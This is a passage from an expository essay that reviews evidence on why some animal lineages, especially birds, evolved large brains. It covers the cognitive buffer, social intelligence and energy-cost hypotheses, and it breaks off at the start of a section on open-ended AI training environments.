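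Unlike the buffer hypothesis, the expensive brain hypothesis explains the correlation between relative brain size and life expectancy by the time and parental care that a large brain takes to grow. If slow development were the whole explanation, brain size should stop predicting life expectancy in a model that includes development, but it still did. The effect was small but consistent. The coefficient for relative brain size was 0.22 without the developmental variables, 0.18 with development time and clutch size added, and 0.16 in a model with the age of first breeding, which was available for only 89 species. A coefficient of 0.22 means that when a brain is larger than expected by one standard deviation of log brain mass, log life expectancy is 0.22 standard deviations higher.

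Zoo parrots test the buffer hypothesis only indirectly, because they have regular meals, veterinary care and no predators, which leaves a clever parrot few problems to solve. Smeele and colleagues chose captive birds so that they could measure ageing with as few outside causes of death as possible. Ageing is relevant to the hypothesis because, if clever ancestors seldom died young, natural selection would have more strongly favoured bodies that last. But cleverness and long life would also go together if long life came first and made learning more worthwhile. Smeele and colleagues expected a strong effect of diet in that case and found none, though they measured diet by protein content, which is a poor guide to how much skill a food requires.

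The parrot study's only measure of environmental variability is the range of latitudes where a species lives. This crude proxy mixes regular seasons with irregular weather, and it had no large effect on life expectancy.

### Variable habitats

The studies of survival and lifespan do not show whether changing habitats made brains larger in the first place. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, one of the most thorough studies of the question. They measured the brain volumes of 4,744 museum specimens from 1,217 species by filling the skulls with lead shot and pouring the shot into syringes. They tracked the habitats with 15 years of satellite images showing how green the vegetation was, which is a closer guide to food than temperature or rainfall. Their main analysis covered birds that stay in one region all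 year.

Relative to body size, brains were larger where vegetation greenness varied more within the year, where snow lay longer, and where greenness varied more between years. Only the variation between years is a reasonable measure of unpredictability, because winter comes at about the same time each year and snow cover partly measures harshness.

The three measures also tend to vary together, so Sayol and colleagues combined them into two independent scales. The first, which captured 79% of the variation between habitats, rises with all three measures and is highest near the poles. It can't distinguish an irregular habitat from one with a long, regular winter. The second captured 16% and rises with differences between years but hardly at all with seasonality. It is high in places at lower latitudes with occasional droughts. Larger brains were associated with higher values on both scales,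 and the association with the second is the best evidence in the study that unpredictability matters apart from the seasons. However, 15 years is a short record for judging the conditions in which brains evolved.

Overall, the two scales accounted for only about 4% of the variation in brain size, most of which reflects body size. The figure was 19% among woodpeckers and their relatives and 44% among owls. The order that includes grouse and pheasants was an exception, perhaps because some of these birds live on poor food that is available all year, such as conifer needles, and have little need to explore. Migratory birds, which escape the winter, showed no link between brain size and environmental variation. The association in resident birds held up when Sayol and colleagues allowed for diet, development and three measures of social life, though they admit that these measures may miss important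 parts of birds' social lives.

To study the order of events, they reconstructed on the family tree when lineages had moved between the tropics and temperate regions. They then compared a model in which brain size drifts at random with models in which it evolves toward a different value in each region. One of the latter fitted best, and its estimates suggested that brains grew larger after lineages left the tropics. But temperate regions differ from the tropics mostly in having stronger seasons, and the reconstruction didn't separate drought-prone parts of the tropics from steady ones. It therefore tested the effect of seasonality far more than that of unpredictability.

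Sayol and colleagues also accept that facilitation, in which the large brains came first, could explain the pattern, either instead of selection or alongside it. They argue that this would still fit the buffer hypothesis, because a large brain uses so many resources that selection would be unlikely to maintain one unless it helped its owner. That would explain why the brains stayed large, but not how they became large. Carlos Botero's group later tested the order of events in birds and found that large brains were no more likely to evolve in variable habitats than in stable ones, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Which came first*.

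## The social intelligence hypothesis: other individuals as the source of uncertainty

If large brains were no more likely to evolve in variable habitats than in stable ones, the pressure may have come from somewhere else. According to the social intelligence hypothesis, it came mainly from other members of the same species. Solitary animals also have to find food and avoid predators, but a monkey in a group lives with a few dozen others who want the same fruit and remember past fights, and whose next moves depend partly on its own.

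### The versions of the hypothesis

Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018), in *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, trace the idea to papers by Chance and Mead (1953) and Alison Jolly (1966), but credit Nick Humphrey's "The social function of intellect" (1976) with starting the research that followed. Jolly and Humphrey argued that the complexity of primate social life had driven primate intelligence. Later authors disagreed about which part of social life was difficult.

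Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten, who edited a book on "Machiavellian intelligence" in 1988, emphasised competition. An animal that outwits its rivals gets more food and mates, so selection favours rivals that are harder to outwit, and then still cleverer competitors. Hahn and colleagues add that in such a contest an animal can gain by raising its rivals' uncertainty as well as by reducing its own. Deception raises rivals' uncertainty, and it makes the environment hostile in Sterelny's sense.

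Robin Dunbar made the hypothesis testable across species in 1992, when he linked the size of the neocortex, the outer part of the mammalian brain, to the size of primate groups. The usual explanation is that animals in larger groups have more relationships to remember and manage. In a group of five, each animal has four relationships of its own, and there are six among the others. In a group of 50, those numbers are 49 and 1,176. To predict who will support whom in a fight, an animal has to follow some of the relationships among the others too.

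*Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* reports that brain size is linked to group size only in monkeys, apes and humans. In other mammals and in birds, species that form pairs have larger brains than polygamous species. This led to a version of the hypothesis in which the difficult task is coordinating with one long-term partner. *Social bonds in birds are associated with brain size* (2010) supports this version, reporting a strong relationship between relative brain size and pair-bonding, shared parental care and stable relationships. However, Hardie and Cooney (2022), in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, compared 1,886 species and found that the effects of social bonding contradicted the hypothesis. Biologists also dispute whether diet predicts primate brain size better than group size does.

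The cooperative version is mainly about humans. Henrike Moll and Michael Tomasello proposed it in 2007 as the Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis, after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. The uncertainty comes from having to communicate and work together toward joint goals, much as in the human stages of Tomasello's later scheme. But it is not obvious why cooperation should be hard. Hahn and colleagues point out that when two mates have all their offspring together, each benefits from being as predictable as possible to the other, which would make the relationship easier to manage.

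### How social uncertainty renews itself

A rival that has become predictable can change its behaviour, but weather does not respond to being predicted. A bird that learns to predict rain from the clouds gets wet less often without changing the weather.

The game of matching pennies shows the difference. Two players each put down a coin without seeing the other's. If both coins show heads or both show tails, the guesser wins the round, and otherwise the opponent does. Suppose the opponent shows heads 70% of the time. A guesser who tosses its coin wins half the rounds, but one that notices the habit and always shows heads wins 70%. If *p* is the opponent's chance of showing heads and *q* is the guesser's, the guesser's chance of winning is:

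W = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

When *p* is 0.7, this equals 0.3 + 0.4*q*, which is highest when *q* is 1. Setting *q* to 0.7 to copy the opponent would win only 58% of rounds.

But always showing heads is also a habit, and an opponent that spots it can switch to tails and win every round until the guesser notices. Each player's learning makes the other's knowledge out of date, so uncertainty keeps returning in a way that it does not with a drought. AI researchers use the term autocurriculum for a sequence of challenges that learning agents create for one another in this way.

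The opponent can also prevent the guesser from gaining any advantage by tossing its coin. When *p* is 0.5, the guesser wins 50% of rounds whatever it does, so the memory and attention it spends on tracking its opponent are wasted. Even a simple opponent can do this if it has some way to act at random. Total unpredictability would therefore favour simple players over sophisticated ones.

The value of learning also depends on how many others have habits to exploit. If a quarter of opponents still show heads 70% of the time and the rest toss their coins, a learner wins 55% of rounds overall. If its extra brain tissue is a disadvantage equivalent to five fewer wins in every hundred rounds, it does no better than a coin-tosser. As learners become more common, players with habits lose more often, so habits become rarer and learning becomes less useful. If the learners then die out, habits become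 harmless again and learners can return. Mutual adaptation could cycle in this way without producing ever more sophisticated minds.

Social life can keep selecting for more sophisticated agency only if other individuals remain partly predictable, and there are good reasons to think they do. Hahn and colleagues note that individual animals often differ consistently in how they behave, which gives others something to learn. Few relationships are purely competitive, and an animal that behaves at random toward its allies soon becomes useless to them.

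### When social life requires cognition

According to Hahn and colleagues, keeping track of others is useful when individuals behave differently from one another, meet repeatedly, and have conflicting interests. If everyone behaved alike, the same rule would work for all of them. An animal gains nothing by remembering an individual it will never meet again, and a partner with identical interests has no reason to mislead it.

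Otherwise, simple rules can be enough. An animal can avoid many fights by giving way to larger or more brightly coloured rivals. Termites build elaborate mounds although no termite knows the overall design.

Social life can also reduce uncertainty. A bird that hears an alarm call learns about a hawk it has not seen. Because ignoring a true alarm may be fatal, the bird is better off responding no matter who called, so it doesn't need to know its neighbours individually. Similarly, copying what most others do lets an animal learn about local conditions with little effort.

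An animal may track some companions and not others. Jackdaws in a flock can follow simple rules about keeping their distance, but a paired bird stays close to its mate even among hundreds of others. In a field experiment that Hahn and colleagues describe, researchers divided wild jackdaws into two groups and rewarded them at automated feeders for feeding with birds from their own group. The jackdaws soon dropped companions that brought no reward and kept those that did, but they stayed with their mates regardless of the effect on their food supply.

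Some comparisons across species fit these conditions. Dieter Lukas and Tim Clutton-Brock found that mammals living in stable, cooperative groups of close relatives have smaller brains, as one would expect if relatives have fewer conflicts. Ashton and colleagues cite evidence that primates whose groups regularly split and merge do better on tests of inhibitory control than primates in more stable groups. They also mention the little owl, which has one of the largest forebrains among birds relative to the rest of its brain, though it is not social.

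### Paper wasps that learn faces

Two closely related paper wasps make a good test of these conditions. Queens of *Polistes fuscatus* often share a nest and come into conflict, and they recognise one another by their facial markings, whereas females of *Polistes metricus* nest alone.

Sheehan and Tibbetts (2011), in *Specialized Face Learning Is Associated with Individual Recognition in Paper Wasps*, tested how well the two species learn faces. According to Live Science's *Wasps Wired to Recognize Each Other's Faces*, the researchers trained 12 *P. fuscatus* wasps to tell two faces apart, one marking an electrified part of the apparatus and the other a safe part that moved between trials. They repeated the test with other pairs of images, such as black-and-white shapes, caterpillars and faces without antennae. The wasps learned normal faces faster and more accurately than the other images.

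*P. metricus* did no better than chance on faces, according to Discover's *Sociable wasps have an eye for faces*. It learned patterns and caterpillars as quickly and accurately as *P. fuscatus*, so slower learning in general does not explain its failure on faces. *Intraspecific Variation in Learning* (2018) found a similar difference within *P. fuscatus*. Workers were worse at learning and remembering faces than nest-founding queens, whose contests for dominance depend on recognition.

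This strongly supports the view that conflict among familiar individuals favours a particular skill. It gives much weaker support to the view that conflict favours sophisticated agency, because a wasp can recognise a rival without planning or weighing options. The skill didn't need much extra brain tissue either. *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* cites a comparison that found no discernible difference in the size of the visual brain areas between wasps that learn faces and relatives that don't, so a study of brain size would have missed the difference in skill. Social life may not even be necessary for the skill, since *Individual recognition in a jumping spider (Phidippus regius)* reports it in an animal that does not live in groups.

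### Magpies and babblers

Evidence from Western Australian magpies bears more directly on executive control. Ashton and colleagues gave wild magpies from 14 groups of three to 12 birds four non-social tasks. A bird had to reach food by going around a transparent barrier, learn which colour of lid hid food, relearn this after the colours were swapped, and remember which of several wells held food. Birds in larger groups did better overall. Differences in food intake, body size, fear of new objects and time spent on the task did not explain the result.

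Ashton and colleagues also tested young magpies 100, 200 and 300 days after they left the nest. The link with group size appeared only as the birds grew older, which suggests that living in a large group helped their abilities develop. This is development within one lifetime, whereas the social intelligence hypothesis is about evolution. The two would be connected if better performance helped magpies reproduce, and it may, since females with higher scores raised more chicks to independence. Their scores predicted breeding success better than their body mass or foraging efficiency did.

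Ashton and colleagues couldn't move birds between groups, so they couldn't show that group size caused the difference. Smulders (2018), in *Smarter through group living?*, also asks whether the common factor behind the four scores is cognition or motivation. A magpie that is more motivated to get the food might need fewer attempts on all four tests.

Later studies also disagree on what makes a large group demanding. *Social Interactions Are Related to Cognitive Development in Western Australian Magpie Fledglings* found that an individual's social contacts predicted its cognitive test score better than group size did. Fledglings that received aggression from more birds did better at 300 days. But *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies* found that birds involved in aggression with more members of their group did worse, while those that received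 aggression more often did better.

Southern pied babblers in the Kalahari also live in groups, but Soravia, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, found no link between group size and the scores of 38 babblers on three similar tasks. They suggest that babbler and magpie groups pose different problems. In a babbler group, one dominant pair produces about 95% of the young, and the helpers are mostly relatives. In a magpie group, several birds breed, relatedness is low, and adults can choose whether to help with the chicks. Magpies therefore have more to negotiate, as the conditions set out by Hahn and colleagues would predict.

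However, Soravia and colleagues offered this explanation after seeing the result. The babbler groups had only two to seven adults, so group size varied less, which made an effect harder to detect. The relevant analysis used 32 birds, enough to detect a moderate effect but not a small one. The link with breeding was also reversed in babblers. Their model, based on 19 dominant birds, implies that a bird scoring one standard deviation higher produced about 16% fewer fledglings a year. Even if social life improves cognition, then, selection need not favour the improvement.

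### Small brains in group-living woodpeckers

Woodpeckers do not fit easily with any version of the hypothesis in which larger groups simply need larger brains. *Living in stable social groups is associated with reduced brain size* (Fedorova, Evans and Byrne, 2017) compared woodpecker species that live alone, in pairs or in groups, and found that living in stable groups was associated with smaller brains. Byrne also helped to develop the Machiavellian version of the hypothesis. Fedorova measured the brain cavities of museum specimens, and the team controlled for body size and shared ancestry (University of St Andrews, *Woody Woodpecker laughs in the face of politics*, 2017). The sample covered 61 species (The Human Evolution Blog, *From woodpeckers to apes competition drives the correlation between brain size*, 2017).

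Babbler species in long-lasting, larger groups had the smallest brains, and it made no difference whether pairs stayed together for years or met only to breed. Audubon reports that the species had similar diets and habitats, which makes an ecological explanation less likely. Fedorova and colleagues propose that group living is mentally demanding only when members compete as individuals. Where members mainly cooperate, they can share the work of survival and save energy on brain tissue. The babbler results fit this proposal, but the study did not measure how much the birds competed.

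### How minds shape societies

Hahn and colleagues describe minds and societies as shaping each other in a loop. An animal predicts how a companion will behave, acts on the prediction, and updates it according to what happens. Dwarf mongooses, for example, keep track of how much each groupmate watches for predators, and groom the most helpful ones more. Many such choices together determine who spends time with whom, and the next generation grows up in the resulting network. That generation faces different problems from its parents, so selection may favour different abilities.

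This complicates the evidence from group size. A link between large groups and large brains could mean that living in large groups selected for intelligence, or that more intelligent animals were better at holding large groups together. Unlike drought, sociality is not an external pressure, so knowing whether large groups or large brains came first is less help in choosing between these explanations.

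Something outside the loop, such as predators or the distribution of food, must also have first brought the animals together and given them something to compete for. Hahn and colleagues include these ecological factors in their scheme, and in the wasps, limited resources made the queens compete. Social uncertainty therefore better explains why cognition kept evolving once animals lived together than why they first needed it. Ashton and colleagues doubt that social and ecological problems can be separated. A western scrub-jay has to remember where it hid its winter food, which is an ecological problem, but if another jay is watching, it also has to prevent a theft.

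The loop doesn't always lead to more demanding societies. A subordinate can avoid the uncertainty of being near a dominant animal by staying away from it. In some species, the young inherit their parents' companions, so they don't have to assess strangers. Species with different societies can also have similar abilities. Leadbeater and Thornton (2025), in *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, describe a comparison of rhesus macaques, which have a strict, aggressive hierarchy, with the more tolerant Barbary macaques. The two species did equally well on tests of social cognition. The researchers who compared them suggest that rhesus macaques might use their knowledge of what others can see to compete for food, while Barbary macaques use it to coordinate friendly contact.

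## The case that unpredictability was not the driver: energy, earlier capacities and cheaper strategies

The cognitive buffer hypothesis and the social intelligence hypothesis both explain large brains by their benefits. But even if a clever animal copes better with bad years or scheming rivals, those problems may not have made it clever. Almost every animal faces some unpredictability, and flexible behaviour would help a frog too, yet frogs have small brains. Something besides usefulness must therefore determine which lineages evolve large brains.

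### The energy a brain needs

An animal can rest its muscles when food runs short, but its brain keeps using energy at nearly the same rate. Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik based the expensive brain hypothesis on this fact in 2009. Luo, Zhong and colleagues explain in *Seasonality and brain size are negatively associated in frogs* (2017) that a larger brain can evolve only if the animal takes in more energy, spends less on other organs, or both.

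Suppose an animal's brain needs 10 units of energy a day. If the animal finds 100 units a day in summer and 50 in winter, its brain uses 10% of its intake in summer and 20% in winter. The worst months therefore limit how large the brain can be. If energy limits brain size this way, brains should be smaller where food periodically runs short. The cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts larger brains there, because a flexible animal finds food that others miss.

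Both effects can occur in the same group of animals. Graber, van Schaik and Isler (2016) separate the seasonality of the environment, such as the yearly swing in plant growth, from the seasonality of an animal's own energy intake. The difference between the two is a measure of buffering. If plant growth in a forest varies by 60% over the year and a monkey's intake varies by 20%, the monkey has buffered most of the change. The expensive brain hypothesis predicts small brains in species whose own intake swings widely, and the cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts more buffering in species with large brains.

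The evidence from primates is mixed. Luo and colleagues consider lemurs and their relatives the best support for the expensive brain hypothesis, because species in more seasonal habitats have smaller brains, but they note that the cognitive buffer hypothesis has also found support in this group. *Hominin geographical range dynamics and relative brain size* used climate and satellite data on the ranges of living primates and found no correlation between relative brain size and seasonality, across all primates or within the main groups. A hard season limits brain growth but also rewards flexibility, so the two effects may cancel out in such a comparison. Range data alone cannot show whether this happened, because they don't include what the animals ate.

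Luo and colleagues looked for the same effects in frogs. They collected 171 males of 30 species in the Hengduan Mountains of China and weighed their brains. Species from places where the temperature varied more over the year had smaller brains for their body size, though the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). The variability of rainfall and the length of the dry season had no such link with brain size. Luo and colleagues suggest that temperature matters more because it more strongly affects the number of insects, the frogs' main food. Brains are also a greater energy burden for cold-blooded animals. A gram of frog brain uses about as much energy as a gram of mouse brain, but a cold-blooded animal's whole-body metabolic rate is more than ten times lower.

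This is evidence about winter more than about unpredictability. Luo and colleagues found no link between brain size and how much temperatures varied from year to year (p = 0.634), although 30 species are too few to rule one out. Studies within single species have mixed results. *Brain size variation along altitudinal gradients in the Asiatic Toad (Bufo gargarizans)* describes a study of Andrew's toad in which brains were larger where the active season was longer, as the expensive brain hypothesis predicts. But *Geographic Variation in Organ Size in a Toad (Duttaphrynus melanostictus)* (Deng, Jin and colleagues, 2023) found no link between brain size and altitude or latitude in the Asian common toad, possibly because it covered only five populations.

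A defender of the cognitive buffer hypothesis can reply that frogs hibernate through the lean season. *How hibernation in frogs drives brain and reproductive evolution in opposite directions* reports that species with longer hibernation have smaller brains and invest more in reproduction. A hibernating frog lives on stored energy, so being clever would not help it then, whereas a raven has to find food all winter. Luo and colleagues themselves think it is too early to reject the cognitive buffer hypothesis for frogs, partly because nobody has clearly shown that frogs with larger brains are better at solving problems.

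The energy problem is worst for the young, which must grow both a body and a brain before they are good at finding food. In *Parental provisioning drives brain size in birds*, Griesser, Drobniak and colleagues (2023) therefore compared how much energy parents put into their offspring across 1,176 bird species. Altricial chicks, such as those of songbirds and parrots, hatch helpless and depend on their parents for food, while precocial chicks, such as those of ducks and chickens, soon walk about and feed themselves. They found that body mass, the chicks' developmental state at hatching, relative egg size and how long parents feed the young together strongly predict a species' relative brain size. The benefits of a large brain in finding food or dealing with companions explained only a modest part of the variation.

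Development also mattered in other comparisons. Hardie and Cooney found that the state in which chicks hatch and the way a species forages both had highly significant effects on brain size across birds. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* reports that the number of adults caring for the young made no difference to brain size in birds, but this number varies little because both parents feed the young in about 90% of species.

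Szymon Drobniak, one of Griesser's co-authors, told Jagiellonian University that birds' brains began to change size only after parental care changed. If he is right, birds that do not feed their chicks are unlikely to evolve very large brains, however unpredictable their habitat.

Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025), in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, extended the argument to all vertebrates, analysing newborn size in 2,580 species and body temperature in 1,059. Species with larger newborns had larger adult brains in mammals, in birds, and in sharks and their relatives. Across all vertebrates, warmer bodies also went with larger brains, and newborn size and body temperature strengthened each other's effect. Song and colleagues point out that birds and mammals with the simplest diets and social lives still have much larger brains than fishes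 with more complex ones, so differences in how difficult life is cannot explain the overall pattern.

However, warmth and well-fed young explain how a lineage could support a large brain, but not why a large brain was useful. Song and colleagues accept this, writing that a high and stable body temperature permits large brains where they are adaptive. The cognitive buffer hypothesis could still explain why they were adaptive, and it already counts a long childhood among the disadvantages that a longer life must offset. The energy argument shows that unpredictability was not enough on its own, but unpredictability may still have played a part once a lineage could support more brain tissue.

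### Large brains before variable habitats

The order of events challenges the hypothesis more directly. Carlos Botero had found that mockingbirds in variable habitats sing more elaborate songs, which seemed to support the cognitive buffer hypothesis. Washington University in St. Louis reports that he came to doubt this interpretation because his study did not show that cleverer birds survived better, and did not establish whether the cleverness or the habitat came first. He, Trevor Fristoe and Andrew Iwaniuk then tested these two points separately in a 2017 study.

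For the first, they used the North American Breeding Bird Survey, in which volunteers drive set routes each year and count every bird they see or hear at regular stops. For each of 126 species, the team estimated the long-term population trend and measured instability by how far the population strayed from that trend from year to year. They scored habitats on a scale from cold places with unpredictable temperatures to hot places with erratic rain, and counted both ends as variable.

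Small-brained species had less stable populations in more variable habitats, while the populations of large-brained species stayed fairly steady everywhere. Relative brain size had no detectable effect on stability on average (p = 0.82), but its effect depended on how variable the habitat was (p < 0.001). This is the pattern we would expect if large brains buffer populations against variable conditions, and it is better evidence for buffering than the link between large brains and low death rates. Long life is a poor alternative explanation, because long-lived species had steadier populations than short-lived ones only in the mildest and most predictable places.

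Both ends of the scale are harsh as well as unpredictable, so the brain may be protecting birds against hardship of any kind. The team also repeated the analysis with a model that allowed for crowding, which can make populations rise and fall even in a steady habitat. They could do this for only 27 species, and the effect was then borderline significant (p = 0.04 or 0.06, depending on how they handled uncertainty about the family tree).

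To work out the order of events, the team analysed 1,288 non-migratory species from around the world. They classed each species as having a large or small brain for its body size and as living in a stable or variable habitat, which gives four combinations. In the model, a lineage can change only one trait at a time, so it can move from each combination to two others, giving eight rates of change. Each rate is roughly the chance that a lineage makes that change in a given period.

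Nobody knows which combinations extinct ancestors had. But for any set of eight rates, a computer can add up the probabilities of all the possible histories on the family tree to calculate how likely those rates were to produce the species alive today. It tries many sets of rates, spending most of its time on those that fit best. The researchers then compare particular pairs of rates.

If small-brained lineages became large-brained at a rate of 1% per million years in stable habitats and 3% in variable ones, that would be evidence that variable habitats selected for large brains. If large-brained lineages moved from stable to variable habitats at a rate of 3% per million years and small-brained ones at 1%, that would be evidence that large brains facilitated the move.

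Botero's team found no sign of selection. Large brains were no more likely to evolve in variable habitats than in stable ones, whichever cutoffs the team used to define "large" and "variable". With both cutoffs at the median, large brains seemed slightly more likely to evolve in stable habitats, though the evidence barely passed the team's threshold. The team did find strong evidence for facilitation. Large-brained lineages moved into variable habitats more readily than small-brained ones, and the difference vanished only with very strict cutoffs. Brain size did not affect moves into stable habitats, so large-brained birds were not simply quicker to change habitats.

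Parrots, bowerbirds and hornbills fit this pattern well. They have some of the largest brains among birds relative to body size, and the reconstruction showed no sign that their ancestors had lived in especially harsh or variable habitats. In other groups, a large-brained lineage may instead have stayed where it was while the climate became more variable and its small-brained neighbours died out.

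The method's main weakness is that it sorts every species into one of two classes. With the cutoff at the median, birds at the 49th and 51st percentiles of relative brain size fall into different classes, while a lineage whose brain grows from the 55th percentile to the 95th after moving into a variable habitat stays in the same one. The model therefore misses the kind of growth that the cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts. The team also tried cutoffs at the 30th and 75th percentiles, which would detect some of this growth but miss changes elsewhere on the scale. Sayol and colleagues, who kept brain size as a continuous measure, found signs that brains grew after lineages left the tropics, though they divided habitats only into tropical and temperate.

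The habitat classes are also flawed. A species counted as living in a variable habitat if it scored high for either cold, changeable temperatures or dryness and erratic rain, so an Arctic grouse and a desert lark could be in the same class. Both scores combined seasonality with unpredictability. The test is therefore good evidence that variable climates in general did not drive most of the large increases in birds' brain size, but weaker evidence about unpredictability itself.

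Defenders also reply that the rainforest may be quite variable for parrots. Its climate is steady, but its fruit trees ripen in different places at different times. Botero suggested to Washington University in St. Louis that, because many of the seeds and fruits parrots eat contain toxins, the birds have to vary their diet and keep track of where and when each food is available. But his team also warned against stretching "variability" to cover every such case, since remembering where a tree is and solving a new problem may be different skills that evolved for different reasons. If any demanding diet counts as a variable environment, the hypothesis cannot be falsified. Tomasello's broad use of "unpredictability" has the same problem.

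### Coping with a small brain

Even where conditions are highly variable, animals can survive without a large brain. Migrating birds leave for the winter, and frogs hibernate. A species can also hedge its bets by producing varied offspring, so that some suit whatever conditions come. In *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, Fristoe and Botero found that many birds that stay all year do well with small brains.

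They divided the world into six zones by climate and compared the brain sizes of the 1,280 resident bird species in their sample. For each zone, they drew the same number of species at random from the worldwide list 10,000 times to see what chance alone would produce. In most zones, brain sizes followed a bell curve. In the coldest zones, where temperatures are most variable and least predictable, there were more large-brained and more small-brained species than chance would produce, and hardly any in between. Migratory species that breed in the same regions showed no such gap, which suggests that winter is responsible.

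Large-brained residents such as ravens and Canada jays get through the winter by hiding food in advance, foraging together or switching between ways of finding food. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Big brains or big guts*, Fristoe explains that small-brained residents such as ptarmigan and spruce grouse eat buds, twigs and conifer needles, which are available all winter but take a large gut to digest. Gut tissue, like brain tissue, uses a lot of energy, so a bird can hardly maintain both a large gut and a large brain.

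The small-brained species in the coldest regions have other traits that make up for this. Almost none have small bodies, and they lay many eggs, so a species such as the willow ptarmigan may lose many adults in a hard winter but soon replaces them. In the tropics, by contrast, many small-brained birds breed slowly.

Fristoe and Botero suggest that birds with medium-sized brains do badly because their brains aren't good enough to find food all winter but use too much energy for the birds to maintain a large gut. Suppose three species live in the same cold region, each with 100 adults. Every year the small-brained species loses 60 adults and raises 65 young, while the large-brained species loses 15 and raises 20. The medium-brained species loses 50 and raises only 40, so its population shrinks and eventually disappears. Fristoe and Botero did not measure these rates, so the example shows only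 that a gap in brain sizes could arise this way.

Eating twigs also makes a ptarmigan's life more predictable. It faces weather as erratic as a raven does, but it can nearly always find food. The unpredictability an animal faces therefore depends partly on its diet, so a measure of climate probably can't predict brain size without information about how each species lives.

Defenders of the cognitive buffer hypothesis can point out that the large-brained strategy was the more common of the two, and that their hypothesis never ruled out other ways of surviving. This is true, but they still have to explain why some lineages used one strategy and some the other. Fristoe and Botero again point to traits that came earlier. Grouse belong to an order of birds that originated in the tropics, and their small brains, tough diet and fast breeding probably existed before they lived through northern winters.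 On this view, cold regions mostly sorted lineages that already differed and did little to create the differences.

### Reorganising the nervous system to save energy

All of these arguments are about brain size. In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) argue that the most important changes were in how nervous systems are organised, above all in the route information takes from the senses to movement. They propose five types of organisation.

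| Type | Example | How information flows | What became possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Hydra | Locally, between nearby sensors and muscles | Simple learning, such as ignoring a harmless touch |
| Centralised | Flatworms | One way, from the senses through a simple brain to the body | Combining several senses; coordinating complex bodies |
| Recurrent | Insects | In loops that feed results back to earlier stages | Working memory; selective attention |
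| Laminated | Vertebrates | Through many loops running side by side and interacting | Predicting the results of actions over different spans of time |
| Reflective | Humans | As in the laminated type, but the brain can also represent and change the flow itself | Learning better ways to solve problems; efficient use of language |

Barron and colleagues propose that each new type spread because it did the same jobs with fewer resources. An animal that needs to combine information from ten sense organs could link every organ directly to every other, which takes 45 connections, or link each one to a central hub, which takes ten. A one-way network needs eight layers of cells to process a signal in eight steps, but a loop can send the signal through the same layer eight times. The loop is slower and harder to train, but it needs less tissue.

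In this account, an animal with the new organisation may at first do nothing that its ancestors couldn't do, and the abilities that the organisation makes possible evolve later. Barron and colleagues grant that learning is often useful in variable environments, but they think this helps to explain why lineages kept the new types of nervous system, not how those types arose. It is a fallacy to explain the origin of a nervous system by what its distant descendants would use it for, because natural selection cannot favour a trait for its future uses.

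The argument avoids that fallacy but has little direct evidence behind it. Barron and colleagues offer what they call "how possibly" explanations, which describe ways the changes could have happened and leave the testing to others. They spell out the savings for only the first three types and say much less about what started the last two, which are the most relevant to executive control.

The argument also doesn't conflict much with the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which mostly concerns differences among birds and among mammals. All of these animals have laminated nervous systems, so a saving in wiring made long before they split cannot explain why a crow has a larger brain than a pheasant. The argument is a bigger problem for Tomasello, because lizards, squirrels and chimpanzees also share the laminated type, so his first three stages would be differences within one kind of nervous system.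 He could reply that an efficient layout supplied the machinery and that uncertainty determined how lineages later used it. His explanation doesn't depend on foresight either, since catching a darting insect benefits the lizard that does it.

### Evidence that would separate selection from facilitation

Comparisons of living birds can't be decisive, because researchers have to infer ancestors' brains and habitats from living species. Fossils could show whether brain size or habitat changed first. A fossil skull preserves the space that held the brain, and sediments from the same place can record how erratic the climate was. If unpredictability selected for larger brains, brains within a lineage should have begun to grow after its habitat became less predictable. If large brains instead helped lineages enter erratic habitats, a lineage's first fossils from such a habitat should already show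 large brains. Testing this requires a series of skulls from one lineage before and after its habitat changed, since a few scattered skulls could fit either history.

Models of living species would also be more useful if they treated brain size and habitat as continuous measures, so that growth within the "large-brained" class counted, and separated regular seasons from irregular change between years. They should also include parental feeding, because if feeding changed first, it could have led both to larger brains and to success in difficult habitats. Adding feeding to the two-class model as a third trait would create eight combinations with three ways out of each. Researchers would then have 24 rates to estimate instead of eight, and would need many more evolutionary changes to do so.

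Researchers could distinguish facilitation from selection by studying birds that people released abroad on known dates, because some of these populations now live in less predictable climates than their ancestors did. Facilitation predicts only that larger-brained species were more likely to survive the move, while selection also predicts that brains evolved to be larger afterwards. If researchers raised chicks from the old and new populations in identical conditions, any remaining difference in brain size would be inherited. Larger brains in the populations that moved to less predictable climates would be good evidence that selection can work this way. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence against selection, since a century or two may be too short for brains to change much.

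For parrots and hornbills, the most useful evidence would be a long record of when and where the trees they feed on bear fruit. Researchers would have to decide how to measure the unpredictability of this food before looking at the birds' brains. If species with less predictable fruit turned out to have larger brains, the reply about rainforests would have evidence to support it. Researchers would still need dates showing that the unpredictable fruit supply came before the larger brains.

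## The claim that richer training environments make AI more agentic

Biologists can't rerun the evolution of birds in a different climate, but AI researchers can choose the environments in which their systems learn. In reinforcement learning, a program acts in a training environment, which is a simulated or digital world with its own tasks, and adjusts its behaviour toward whatever earned reward. Some researchers expect richer environments to make AI systems more capable and adaptable, much as Tomasello thinks unpredictable environments made animals. But these researchers mostly write about systems gaining general skills and continually learning new ones, and it takes a further argument to show that this makes the systems more agentic.

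### Open-endedness

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if its output stays both novel and learnable to some observer. The system produces a series of artifacts, which could be aircraft designs, game strategies or successive versions of an AI agent. The observer studies the early ones and tries to predict the later ones. If ℓ(*t*, *T*) is the observer's expected error in predicting artifact number *T* after seeing the first *t*, the two conditions are:

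Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later artifact *T*′ with ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*)

Learnability: whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*)

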